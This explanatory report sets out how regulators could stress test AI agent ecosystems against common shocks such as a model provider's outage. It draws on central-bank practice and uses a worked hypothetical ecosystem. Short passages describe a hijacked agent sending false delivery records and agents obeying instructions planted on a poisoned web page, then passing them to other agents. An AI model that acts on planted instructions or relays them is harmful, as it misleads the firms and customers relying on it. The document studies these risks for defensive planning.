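# Common shock scenarios for stress testing AI agent ecosystems

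## AI agent ecosystems and supervisory stress tests

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions, such as calling other software, sending messages or making payments. Many organisations now run agents, and many of those agents depend on the same few models, data centres and services. A common shock is a single event that disrupts many of these organisations at once because of what they share. For example, the company behind a popular model might suffer an outage or release a faulty update. Financial regulators use stress tests to estimate how much damage a bad event would do. To apply the method to agents, a regulator would have to choose the events, decide how severe they should be, and justify those choices to the people who must spend money preparing for them.

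### What an agent depends on

Suppose a retailer sets up an agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes in about a broken kettle. The retailer's software sends the message to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of actions the agent may take. The model returns a request to look up the order. The software looks it up and sends back the result. The model then requests the delivery record, then a payment of £30, and finally drafts an email. Each round is a separate call to the model, so one refund may take a dozen calls, and it can stop halfway if any of them fails. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) similarly defines agentic systems as ones that plan and carry out tasks of several steps at computer speed, using outside tools and with little human supervision. The speed and light supervision matter for stress testing because they leave people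 little time to notice that something has gone wrong.

The retailer in this example is a deployer, an organisation that runs agents for its own work or for its customers. The model provider runs the model and sells access to it, usually on computers rented from a cloud company. The agent also calls tools, which are outside services and pieces of software such as the payment service, the courier's tracking system or a library of code. It may also deal with other agents, for example if the courier uses one to answer queries. An AI agent ecosystem is all the agents of many deployers, with the models, clouds and tools they share and the links between them.

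A deployer may know little about the systems its agents depend on, because it has contracts with only one or two of the companies involved. A retailer, for example, may have bought a customer-service product from a software firm that chose the model and can change it. A tool may also call a model, and the backup system may run in the same cloud as the main one. Two deployers that chose different products can therefore rely on the same model or cloud, and neither has any particular reason to find out until it fails.

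The Bank of England warns of overlapping exposures through shared suppliers and common software components, and expects firms to be able to identify the external applications, libraries and services connected to their networks. It adds that smaller firms often have less in-house expertise and that some rely more on outside software. The foreword to the European Central Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* likewise says that relying heavily on a few outside providers amplifies operational risk.

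### How a supervisory stress test works

The Bank of England's *Stress testing* describes the purpose of these tests as making sure the financial system can withstand severe scenarios, such as a financial crisis. A stress test has three steps. First, the authority writes a scenario specifying what fails, for whom, how badly, how fast and for how long. In a test of banks, this might be a deep recession with a stated fall in house prices, and every bank receives the same scenario so that the authority can compare their results. Second, either the firms work out the effects from their own books or the authority does so with its own model. Third, the authority reviews the results together and decides how to respond. A bank that does badly may have to hold more capital. Some tests are exploratory, however, and produce lessons rather than a pass or fail.

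Stress tests can also use non-financial shocks. In 2022 the Bank of England asked the providers and users of a British retail payments scheme to model a disruption that damaged the integrity of the scheme's data. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* reports that the responses showed firms needed both another way to deliver payments and a way to reduce the harm while payments failed, such as giving credit to customers who were waiting for money. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, revised its tolerance for payment disruption in light of the test.

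The same distinction applies to agents. A deployer that loses its model can try to switch to another, or it can help the people whose refunds, appointments or deliveries are stuck. A test that covered only the switch would miss much of what matters to the public.

The Bank's 2024 test moved on to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to each other. Participants supplied data and then discussed in workshops how they would respond. One finding was that firms need to understand what disconnection involves, so that they can judge the risk of each link to market infrastructure and keep services running. This is hard to learn from one firm's accounts, because cutting a link also affects others.

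### One firm or the whole system

A stress test of one firm leaves out how other firms react to the shock. A bank takes the fall in prices as given, calculates its losses, and assumes it can sell assets or borrow as planned, even though other banks have similar plans. *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 by the Banque de France and the Bank of England, describes the alternative. The authority includes several kinds of firm, and the markets that connect them, in a single exercise. It applies the same shock to all the firms and tracks how they react to one another. If many firms sell at once, prices fall further and force more sales, so a loss that each firm could have absorbed alone becomes much larger.

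Britain's first exercise of this kind ran from June 2023 to November 2024. The participating firms generally overestimated how much new repo finance (short-term borrowing against securities) would be available to them under stress. A borrowing plan that would work for one firm may fail when every firm follows it. The firms also overestimated the rise in the deposits that clearing houses would demand, an error on the cautious side.

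Deployers of agents could make the same mistake. A retailer whose contracts name a second model provider as a backup would do well in a single-firm test. But the retailer cannot find out alone whether that provider could take on both it and several hundred other firms in the same hour.

The Banque de France and Bank of England describe three ways for an authority to estimate a scenario's effects across a whole system. In a top-down exercise, the authority uses its own models, which it can run often and at short notice, with little work for firms. But these models tend to average out behaviour and so understate the overreactions that make real crises worse. Gaps in the data are a further weakness.

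A bottom-up exercise relies on projections from the firms themselves. These reveal plans and beliefs that no regulatory return contains, but they are slow and expensive to produce, and the authority has to reconcile inconsistent assumptions. Firms may also take less care over a voluntary exercise than over a mandatory return. Worse, some of the most important institutions in a market may not take part because they are foreign or unregulated. Hybrid exercises try to combine the strengths of bottom-up and top-down exercises. In one that the French authorities launched in October 2025, a central model helped to set the scenario and can fill in the behaviour of the rest of the world, while the participants report what they would do day by day.

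The hidden layers described earlier make each approach harder to apply to agents. A top-down model needs a map of which deployers rely on which models, clouds and tools. A bottom-up exercise relies on deployers to identify their own dependencies, which they may not know. A hybrid looks like a more promising start. Providers could report their load and spare capacity, and deployers could report what they would do if they lost service. The regulator would need to be able to get answers from model providers, and most financial regulators have no general authority over them.

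### How far regulators have come

British regulators are moving towards stress tests that include AI, but not yet towards a test of AI agents. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the Bank of England, called on the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. This designation gives financial regulators oversight of suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

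Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". She agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not promise a separate AI test. She offered three projects: analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, working to bring AI scenarios into the existing cyber and operational tests, and simulating trading agents to learn when they might herd (all buy or sell together).

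The Treasury had not designated any critical third parties and was still gathering evidence. The committee gave the Bank some credit but criticised the Treasury for failing to commit to a date, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In the April letter, Breeden cited evidence that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would endanger the system, although the risks might grow quickly. Breeden (2026) sounded more concerned in *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June, saying that authorities should "place higher likelihood on simultaneous multi-firm disruption" and improve their tools for stress testing it in advance. Breeden also conceded that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) described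 this as a possible shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

The main change in between was the ability of new models to find and exploit flaws in software. The Bank's July report describes three possible outcomes. In the best case, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but they have to patch constantly and rely increasingly on a handful of AI providers for their defences. In the worst, unfixed flaws pile up and the risk of a system-wide cyber event rises.

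The intermediate case is the most useful for thinking about agents. In this case, large firms defend themselves well but are still disrupted through shared dependencies. Attackers might compromise a common supplier, the supplier might shut down a service as a precaution, or many firms might struggle to patch and reconnect at the same time. The Bank of England adds that AI may change which scenarios count as "severe but plausible", the usual standard for a stress test, because it makes faster and more correlated disruption more credible.

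The Bank of England has renamed its cyber stress tests Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests (CORSTs). The 2026 test, which began in April, concerns the disruption of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. Its scenario matches that of an industry exercise held in October, and the Bank expects to publish findings in summer 2027. Systemically important firms take part voluntarily and by rotation. The Bank says institutions it does not regulate can join as observers and advisers, so a model provider could presumably help with a test without being a subject of it.

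Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that, according to the November *Financial Stability Report*, the 2027 CORST will include a scenario on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. The test will examine how individual firms and the sector as a whole respond to incidents and restore their services. In December, the financial authorities plan to rehearse how they would coordinate if several such incidents happened at once. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

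Two news accounts bear more directly on shared dependence. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report the Bank's view that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. Sözcü's Turkish-language article *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that AI agents, along with models that anyone can download and run, had made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

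Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank of England was discussing AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not made a decision. The current exercise concerns private markets, though it includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to the technology's development.

All of these plans concern finance, and AI appears in them mostly as a weapon for attackers, an overpriced investment or a trader that might follow the crowd. The 2027 scenario, as Business Quarter describes it, covers sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. That is different from a bank, a hospital and a retailer all losing their agents in the same minute because one model provider has failed. The 2026 cloud scenario comes closer, but it tests the resilience of the financial sector,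 not the agents that many industries run. No regulator is known to have run a stress test on a whole population of agents, so anyone who designs one will have to borrow methods from neighbouring fields and check at each step whether they apply to agents.

### An invented ecosystem

Because there are no figures from a real test, the worked examples use a hypothetical ecosystem with 1,000 deployers and three model providers, A, B and C. In normal conditions, the deployers' agents place 100 units of load on the models, so one unit is 1% of normal demand. Provider A carries 50 units, B 30 and C 20. For simplicity, all deployers are the same size and each normally uses one provider, so 500 use A, 300 use B and 200 use C, and each accounts for 0.1 units of load.

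These numbers are hypothetical. A real ecosystem would be less uniform, with a few very large deployers and many that use several models. The three shares also don't show whether the model providers depend on the same suppliers. If A and C rented their computers from the same cloud company, that company's failure could remove 70 units of service, although no model provider carries more than 50.

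## What makes a shock common

A regulator can classify an event that disrupts many deployers at once as a common shock if they failed because of something they share and each would have failed even if all the others had kept working. The deployers need not know what they share, which may lie several layers down.

"At once" allows some spread in time. A provider may send a faulty update to a tenth of its customers each day, and the failures over those ten days still come from one event. A common shock can also harm some deployers more than others. A retailer can pause refunds for an afternoon with little harm, while a hospital whose agents sort urgent referrals cannot wait that long.

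### Events that resemble a common shock

An idiosyncratic shock hits one deployer because of something specific to that deployer. For example, the retailer might let the password for its payment service expire, leaving its agent unable to pay refunds. Dozens of deployers may have such failures on the same busy day, but only by coincidence.

Contagion is the spread of a failure from one agent or deployer to another through the links between them. Suppose an attacker takes over a courier's agent and uses it to send false delivery records to a retailer's agent, which then pays refunds that nobody is owed. Better security at the courier, or cutting the link between the two firms, would have protected the retailer. Neither would help in a common shock, such as a fault in a model that both firms use, because the failure reaches each firm separately.

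Research on financial crises also distinguishes contagion from common exposure, in which one shock affects many institutions at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and place their study of AI traders closest to common exposure. One incident can involve both. Many agents might read the same poisoned web page, which is a common shock, and then pass the malicious instructions to other agents, which is contagion.

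Similar reactions to the same news are harder to distinguish from a common shock. Trading agents at many firms might read an accurate report of weak earnings and all sell. Every agent and supplier would have worked as intended, and the damage would come from the agents' combined sales. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this possibility in November, along with interactions between agents at different institutions. If the earnings report were false and came from a news service that all the agents used, the service's error would be a common shock, because the service is a shared tool.

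| Event | Example | What would have spared the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Common shock | Provider A's model goes down | Not depending on provider A |
| Idiosyncratic shock | The firm's payment password expires | Better upkeep at the firm |
| Contagion | A courier's hijacked agent sends false records | Better security at the courier, or no link to it |
| Similar reactions | Many agents sell on the same accurate news | Other firms' agents reacting differently |

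The categories are easy to confuse in aggregate data. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that a hidden common cause, contagion and agents responding to their peers can all make losses rise together. A regulator that saw only the number of failed refunds per hour could not tell which of these was responsible. Nagaraj and Lee say that separating the causes takes deliberate design, for example changing which agents can contact one another and watching what happens. A regulator writing a scenario chooses the cause, so the problem matters mainly when it cites a past incident in support of the scenario and has to show that the incident had a shared cause.

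### Why a common shock does not average out

A pool of unrelated risks becomes more predictable as it grows, because high losses for some members tend to be offset by low losses for others. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names, study a pool of agents that share a model. In their set-up, each agent's loss is a shared term plus its own noise. The shared term is usually zero, but a common shock adds a loss to every agent that depends on the model.

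They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Let M be the size of the shock, p its probability, and m the mean of the noise. The tail level t determines how many cases count as the worst: with t = 0.95, they are the worst 5%. Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.4 states that, as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss settles at

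M × p / (1 − t) + m

The expected loss, which is the average over all cases, is only M × p + m.

Suppose a shock has a 2% probability and makes each agent lose 100, on top of ordinary losses that average 1. The expected loss is 100 × 0.02 + 1 = 3. The expected shortfall at t = 0.95, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is 100 × 0.02 / 0.05 + 1 = 41. The shock accounts for two-fifths of those cases, and in them the average agent loses 101. In the other three-fifths, the average agent loses about 1.

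Adding agents does not lower this figure, which is why Nagaraj and Lee call it a floor. Without the shock, it helps a great deal. Suppose each deployer's own losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that small losses are common and large ones rare. A lone deployer loses about 4 on average in its worst 5% of cases. Across 1,000 independent deployers, the average loss per deployer in the worst 5% of cases is about 1.07. A supervisor who saw the deployers withstand ordinary failures together could therefore conclude that the system was very safe, yet learn little about how it would cope with losing a shared model.

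The theorem requires the noise to be independent across agents and of the shock, and to have finite variance. The shock's probability p must be at most 1 − t, so that every case with a shock fits in the tail. If p were 10%, shocks would fill the worst 5% of cases and the expected shortfall would be 101, but the formula would give 201. The theorem also scales the agents' exposure to the shock so that it averages one. In the invented ecosystem, provider A serves only half the deployers. If A's failure caused each of its customers a loss of 100, the average exposure would be a half, and the same reasoning would give a floor of 21 against an expected loss of 2.

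Nagaraj and Lee use a smaller example, with M = 1, p = 0.03, t = 0.95 and m = 0.15. The formula gives a floor of 0.75 against an expected loss of 0.18, and in their simulations of up to 2,048 agents the expected shortfall settled at 0.752. The simulations confirm the algebra but are not evidence about real agents, and Nagaraj and Lee call all their parameters illustrative. They add that the probability of a shock to a whole population of agents is especially hard to estimate, because the historical record may contain one such event or none. The argument that pooling cannot remove a shared loss applies to real ecosystems, but the figure of 41 does not.

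### When agents respond to one another

Agents also read one another's output and act on it, so one agent's error can add to another's loss. If a faulty model leads the courier's agent to give a wrong answer, the retailer's agent may make its own mistake worse by relying on that answer. Nagaraj and Lee represent this by adding a fixed share of the other agents' average loss to each agent's loss. They call this share the agents' responsiveness.

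With a responsiveness of 0.5, an initial average loss of 1 causes a further loss of 0.5, which causes another of 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. By Theorem 2.16, the average loss always equals the loss without interaction divided by one minus the responsiveness. In the worked example, the expected loss rises from 3 to 6 and the floor from 41 to 82. A responsiveness of 0.9 would multiply the original figures by ten.

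Interaction of this kind makes the worst days worse than average only when there is a common shock to amplify. If the probability of the common shock is zero, a responsiveness of 0.5 raises the average loss from 1 to 2, but in a large population the expected shortfall is also 2, so the worst days are no worse than an average day. A stress test would therefore still have to specify the shock, and would use responsiveness to adjust the damage it causes. The model also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the errors agents read, so it leaves out agents that ignore small errors and react sharply to large ones.

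### How much deployers share

The best figures on supplier concentration come from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest sellers of access to models accounted for 54% of model relationships. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated as highly important. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three providers had 73% of cloud relationships and 44% of model relationships.

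The rise may not be as large as it looks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that both the respondents and the questions changed between the surveys. Only 105 of the 196 firms that responded in 2026 completed the full survey, and the results describe those firms, not the sector. The figures also count relationships with providers rather than the amount of work each provider carries, which a stress test would need. A bank that runs one small experiment on a model may count as much as a bank that runs its whole call centre on it. Although 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, which limits the damage a shared failure could do through agents today.

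Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an international survey, found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms must use at least two providers. The second may be a backup, or a firm's call centre may use one provider's model and its programmers another's, in which case a failure at either provider would stop a different part of the firm. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms.

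Insurers have a financial reason to care about this overlap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments that depend on three model providers at over 80%, and warns that a defect at one provider could cause losses at many customers together. It suggests that insurers exclude such losses from their policies for now. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that insurance relies on losses being largely independent, so that premiums from the many customers who are unharmed pay for the few who are harmed. The paper compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that dependence on a few models is the clearest new problem for insurability. Because it maps what insurers offer publicly, it shows how the market views correlated losses but not how often they happen.

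### Whether different models behave differently

Provider shares would overstate the problem if customers of the same provider usually failed in different ways, and understate it if models from different providers made the same mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested the second possibility in September 2026. They gave seven models 64 invented trading situations that varied in the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each model five times in each situation and averaged its trades.

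Any competent trader buys a share that is clearly too cheap, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained. They then measured how correlated the remaining behaviour was in each of the 21 possible pairs of models. Pairs with higher average capability behaved more alike. The researchers used two general measures of capability, both unrelated to trading. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together explained 48% of the variation between pairs on one measure and 58% on the other. Sharing a company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

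The finding about companies is weaker than the finding about capability. The researchers list two models each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of those eight make only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs contain less information than 21 independent observations would. The models traded in a simulation, and it is unknown whether they would make the same mistakes with refunds or medical referrals.

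In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues tested how correlated behaviour affects a market when the shared information is wrong. They filled a simulated market with random traders and replaced some or all of them with copies of one model. Every round, each copy read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. When models made all the trades, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. With neutral comments, all three models they tested had tracked the true value better than the random traders did. Models from both Google and Anthropic followed the false advice, which suggests that a mixture of the two would not have been safe, although the experiment did not include one.

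These results are relevant to scenarios in which agents behave badly, such as those with misleading inputs. They are not evidence about whether two providers' computers would fail on the same day.

### Hard cases

In the invented ecosystem, the rival providers A and C use the same cloud company, so its failure would stop 700 deployers. This is a common shock because all of those deployers depend on the cloud. A scenario is best written at the lowest layer that the affected deployers share, which can be found by tracing each failure down to it. A regulator that classified failures by model name would record two separate outages and treat them as a coincidence. If A alone failed, for reasons unrelated to the cloud, and its customers then overwhelmed C, the common shock would be the loss of A, and the trouble at C would be a consequence of how A's customers responded.

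A new model can also change everyone's risks even if the model itself has no flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview. Trout and colleagues describe it as able to find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser without human help. Even a firm that has never used such a model is exposed if it runs a widely used operating system.

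The release makes later common shocks more likely, but it is not one itself under the definition, because no deployer stops working on the day of the announcement. An attack on the shared operating system would be a common shock, and so would a faulty software update. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports the Bank's view that firms will probably have to update their software more often, and that updates can themselves cause disruption. In the worked example, doubling the probability of the shock from 2% to 4% raises the expected loss from 3 to 5 and the floor from 41 to 81. A regulator would record the release as a reason to take a scenario more seriously, but would still have to name the event that causes the damage.

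The definition fits least well when agents share no supplier. In Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.18, every agent can run a different model, and no shock hits them directly. But the agents rely more on one another in a crisis, which raises losses everywhere, so a large population no longer averages them away. Nagaraj and Lee set the agents' responsiveness to 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress. If ordinary losses average 1 and stress has a 2% probability, as in the worked example, the average loss is about 1.1 in calm conditions and 2.5 under stress. The expected shortfall is about 1.7, compared with an expected loss of 1.1. This gap is much smaller than the gap of 38 that the shared shock produced.

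Nagaraj and Lee describe the rise in deference under stress as a conjecture that no experiment has tested. They cite Hansen and Lee (2025), who repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models relied on their own information in 61–97% of cases, against 46–51% for the professionals. But when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd if doing so was profitable. How much an agent defers to others therefore depends partly on its deployer's instructions.

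In a stress test, this last case should not count as a common shock, because the crisis starts elsewhere, such as in a disorderly market, and the agents make it worse by relying on one another. The exception would be if the deployers had all installed the same software for coordinating agents, and that software made the agents more deferential under pressure. The software would then be a shared tool, and a scenario could be built around its behaviour.

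### Whether backups and varied models break the correlation

Nagaraj and Lee partly accept the reasonable objection that this doesn't apply to a deployer with two providers. They regard two agents on different models as materially safer together than two otherwise identical agents on the same model, and their floor depends on how much of the population shares the exposure. Their model can also be used to check how much variety helps.

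Suppose the deployers split evenly between two providers, which fail independently with a probability of 2% each, and that each failure costs the provider's own customers 100. The expected shortfall at the 95% level is still 41, because each failure does half as much damage but failures are almost twice as frequent, and all of them still fall within the worst 5% of cases. The benefit appears further into the tail. In the worst 1% of cases, the average loss falls from 101 with one provider to 53 with two. A regulator that measured risk only at the 95% level would miss this benefit.

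A working backup does better than a split, because a deployer loses service only if both providers fail. If each provider fails independently in 2% of cases, both fail in 0.04% of cases. If both also use a cloud that fails in 0.5% of cases, the chance of losing both is about 0.54%, more than 13 times as high. The shared cloud accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk, so adding a third provider on that cloud would hardly help. These figures assume that the backup has room for everyone who switches to it. According to Lewis Silkin, only a minority of the British firms had tested their plans for leaving a provider, although they rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace.

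Different models can also respond in the same way to the same situation. Ross and colleagues divide the behaviour that price gaps do not explain into a part shared within a family of models, a part shared by all agents, and a part specific to each agent. Suppose these contribute 4, 3 and 3 units of variance. If everyone used one family, averaging over a large population would remove only the agent-specific part, leaving 7. If the three providers in the invented ecosystem ran separate families, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the agents, about 4.5 would remain. Adding more families could not reduce the variance below 3, because all agents share that part.

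In the simulation, the part common to all agents came mostly from giving every trader the same starting portfolio, which made them run out of cash or shares at similar times. Deployers could create the same effect by giving every agent the same standing instructions or spending limit.

Practitioners have raised a similar concern. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records a February meeting of the AI Consortium, a group chaired by officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Members noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ. They also named short-notice changes by suppliers as a possible source of correlated risk. The minutes summarise a discussion and offer no measurements, but the members' concern is consistent with the arithmetic on the point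 at which a backup stops helping.

A regulator could therefore give deployers credit for having a second provider in some scenarios but not in others. Being able to switch from provider A to provider B protects a deployer when the cause of A's failure doesn't affect B. Switching doesn't help if the cloud beneath both providers fails, or if both models produce the same mistake from the same false information.

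## How a regulator can justify severity and plausibility

Deployers that must spend money preparing for a scenario may object that nothing so severe could happen, and their customers may object that the scenario is too mild. To answer either objection, the regulator has to state exactly how severe the event is and give a reason to believe that an event of that severity could occur.

### What a scenario has to fix

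The scenario "Provider A fails" is too vague to test because it covers both a two-minute fault at night and the loss of the model for the three busiest days of the year. To make it specific, the regulator must make seven choices.

| Choice | Meaning | Example for provider A |
|---|---|---|
| Share | How many deployers the shock reaches | 500 of 1,000 |
| Depth | How much of the service they lose, counting wrong answers as well as missing ones | Every call fails |
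| Duration | Time until normal service returns | Eight hours |
| Speed of onset | Time from the first fault to the full loss | Five minutes |
| Warning | Notice that deployers receive | None |
| Timing | Hour, day and season | 9 a.m. on the Monday before Christmas |
| Replaceability | What else deployers could use, and how soon | B and C work normally but accept no new customers that day |

Warning and speed of onset are easy to confuse. For example, a provider might give six months' notice that it will withdraw a model and then switch it off in a second. The timing of an outage can matter as much as its duration. An outage from midnight to 8 a.m. would barely affect a retailer that pays most of its refunds during office hours.

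It is easy to underestimate how severe a partial failure is, because one refund can take a dozen calls. If 5% of calls fail at random and the retailer's software gives up after any failure, only 54% of these refunds will go through (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). If half of all calls fail, only about one in 4,000 will go through. Retrying each failed call once would raise the 54% to 97%, but only if the second attempt were independent of the first. In a real outage, a call repeated a second later will probably meet the same fault. A scenario with "a 5% error rate" should therefore specify whether the errors are scattered or come in blocks.

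Replaceability is partly an assumption of the scenario and partly a result of the test. The regulator can specify market conditions, such as whether an equivalent model exists and whether its provider is taking customers. It should leave open whether each deployer has a working backup, since the test is meant to find that out. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that firms sort their AI dependencies by how critical and how replaceable each one is. A regulator could use such records to see which dependencies would be hardest to replace.

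### Severity and damage

Severity describes the shock, not the damage that follows from it. In the example above, provider A's outage reaches 500 deployers for eight hours. If 400 of them have working backups, the other 100 lose 800 deployer-hours of service. If only 100 have working backups, the same shock causes a loss of 3,200 deployer-hours, four times as much.

If the regulator graded its scenarios by the damage they caused, it could not tell whether a better result the following year came from better preparation or an easier test. In June the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, reported the results of a hypothetical recession that was similar in severity to the previous year's. The banks' combined capital fell by 1.6 percentage points. Larger loan balances increased losses, but higher interest income more than offset the increase, partly because of the banks' recent performance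 and partly because interest rates fell less in the new scenario. The Federal Reserve could trace such changes to the banks only because it held the shock roughly steady.

The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* notes that harsher scenarios generally produce larger falls in capital, but that the link is "far from mechanical" because it also depends on each bank's business and lending standards. Deployers will differ at least as much in how a shock affects them. In an eight-hour outage, a marketing agency might lose an afternoon's drafts, while a hospital might be left with a queue of unsorted referrals.

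### Plausibility and probability

A scenario is plausible if there is a good reason to think it could happen. A numerical probability is one such reason, but regulators often don't use one. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) published a scenario for 32 banks in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. It said that its scenarios were not forecasts. Banks have to show that they could keep lending in such a recession, however likely it is.

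A regulator has to justify the severity it chose as well as the type of event. A record of two-hour outages shows that a model can fail, but it does little to support a scenario in which the model is unavailable for two weeks.

How strongly a regulator must justify a scenario's severity and plausibility depends on how it will use the results. The Federal Reserve uses its stress test to set capital requirements, which limit what a bank can pay its shareholders, so banks examine the test's numbers closely. An exploratory exercise with no pass mark needs less justification and would be a sensible first test for AI agents.

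### Precedent

A regulator can defend a scenario most simply by showing that something like it has already happened. The regulator collects past events, describes each using the same seven choices, and makes the new scenario about as severe as the worst event.

The Bank of England used precedent to limit the severity of the shock in its first system-wide exercise. According to the Banque de France and Bank of England, no single asset price in the scenario moved by more than it had in some past ten-day period. The Bank also wanted the shock to be large enough to force most participants to act, and it collected basic data from them to work out how large that was.

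AI agents have a short history, so a regulator would have to use precedents from older systems, such as cloud services and payment networks. A precedent supports only the parts of the scenario that the two systems share. A long cloud outage is good evidence of how long a model could be down, since the model runs on the same kind of computers, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens to an agent that stops halfway through a refund.

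The worst event in a short record is also a poor guide to the worst event to come. Suppose conditions stay the same and each year's longest outage is independent of the others. With three years of records, the chance that the next three years will bring a longer outage is one half, because the longest outage of the six years is equally likely to fall in either period. With 30 years of records, the chance is 3 in 33, or 9%. A regulator with three years of data therefore has good reason to test an event worse than any on record, but this argument does not show how much worse. In financial stress testing, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) accepts that an adequate test may need a scenario somewhat beyond what is typical in the historical record.

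### A published rule

A regulator can publish a rule for setting the scenario before it knows what the rule will produce. Firms can then argue about the rule, but they cannot easily claim that an official picked a number to make them fail.

The Federal Reserve's framework, first published in 2013, is the most developed example. Its "severely adverse" scenario reflects conditions in American recessions since the Second World War. The Federal Reserve sets the path of unemployment first. Its original guide called for a rise of three to five percentage points, or in most cases a larger rise if needed to reach 10%. *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) clarified that the rise could be smaller than four points under certain economic conditions. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment began at about 4.5%, so reaching 10% took a rise of nearly 5.5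 points.

The other variables have to be consistent with that path. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describes a small model of the American economy that supplied matching figures for output, income, inflation and parts of the interest rate path in 2026. Without this step, a scenario might combine mass unemployment with rapidly rising wages, and a bank could reasonably call it incoherent.

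In November 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed guides for more variables, and its reasoning on the five-year Treasury yield (the interest rate on five-year US government debt) shows how it develops a guide. Staff looked at four periods of financial stress since the mid-1980s, in which the yield fell by 2.1 to 3.5 percentage points, with an average of 2.7. They left out earlier recessions because monetary policy had worked differently then. The proposed guide allows a fall of 1.5 to 3.5 points, so a scenario can be milder than the average. It also sets a floor of 0.3% for the yield, with a special provision for when the yield is already close to that floor. From a starting yield of 4%, the Federal Reserve could choose any low point between 0.5% and 2.5%.

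The width of that range was a compromise. A single fixed fall of 2.5 points would have been more predictable. The Federal Reserve called that alternative reasonable but wanted to be able to respond to conditions. It might choose a harsher scenario in a long boom, when risks build up, and a milder one early in a recovery, so that the test does not discourage lending when the economy most needs it. It also checked the guide against its own past scenarios and found that the guide would have ruled out its choices for 2024 and 2025 as too harsh. It accepted this in exchange for predictability.

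When a test is predictable, firms can prepare for its formula and neglect everything outside it. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to finalise the reforms (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes the final rules as largely similar to the proposals. The Federal Reserve will invite public comment on its scenarios every year. Governor Michael Barr opposed the change, arguing that it would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility. One new provision may slightly reduce the problem of firms preparing too narrowly. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count, so a bank cannot safely prepare for only one.

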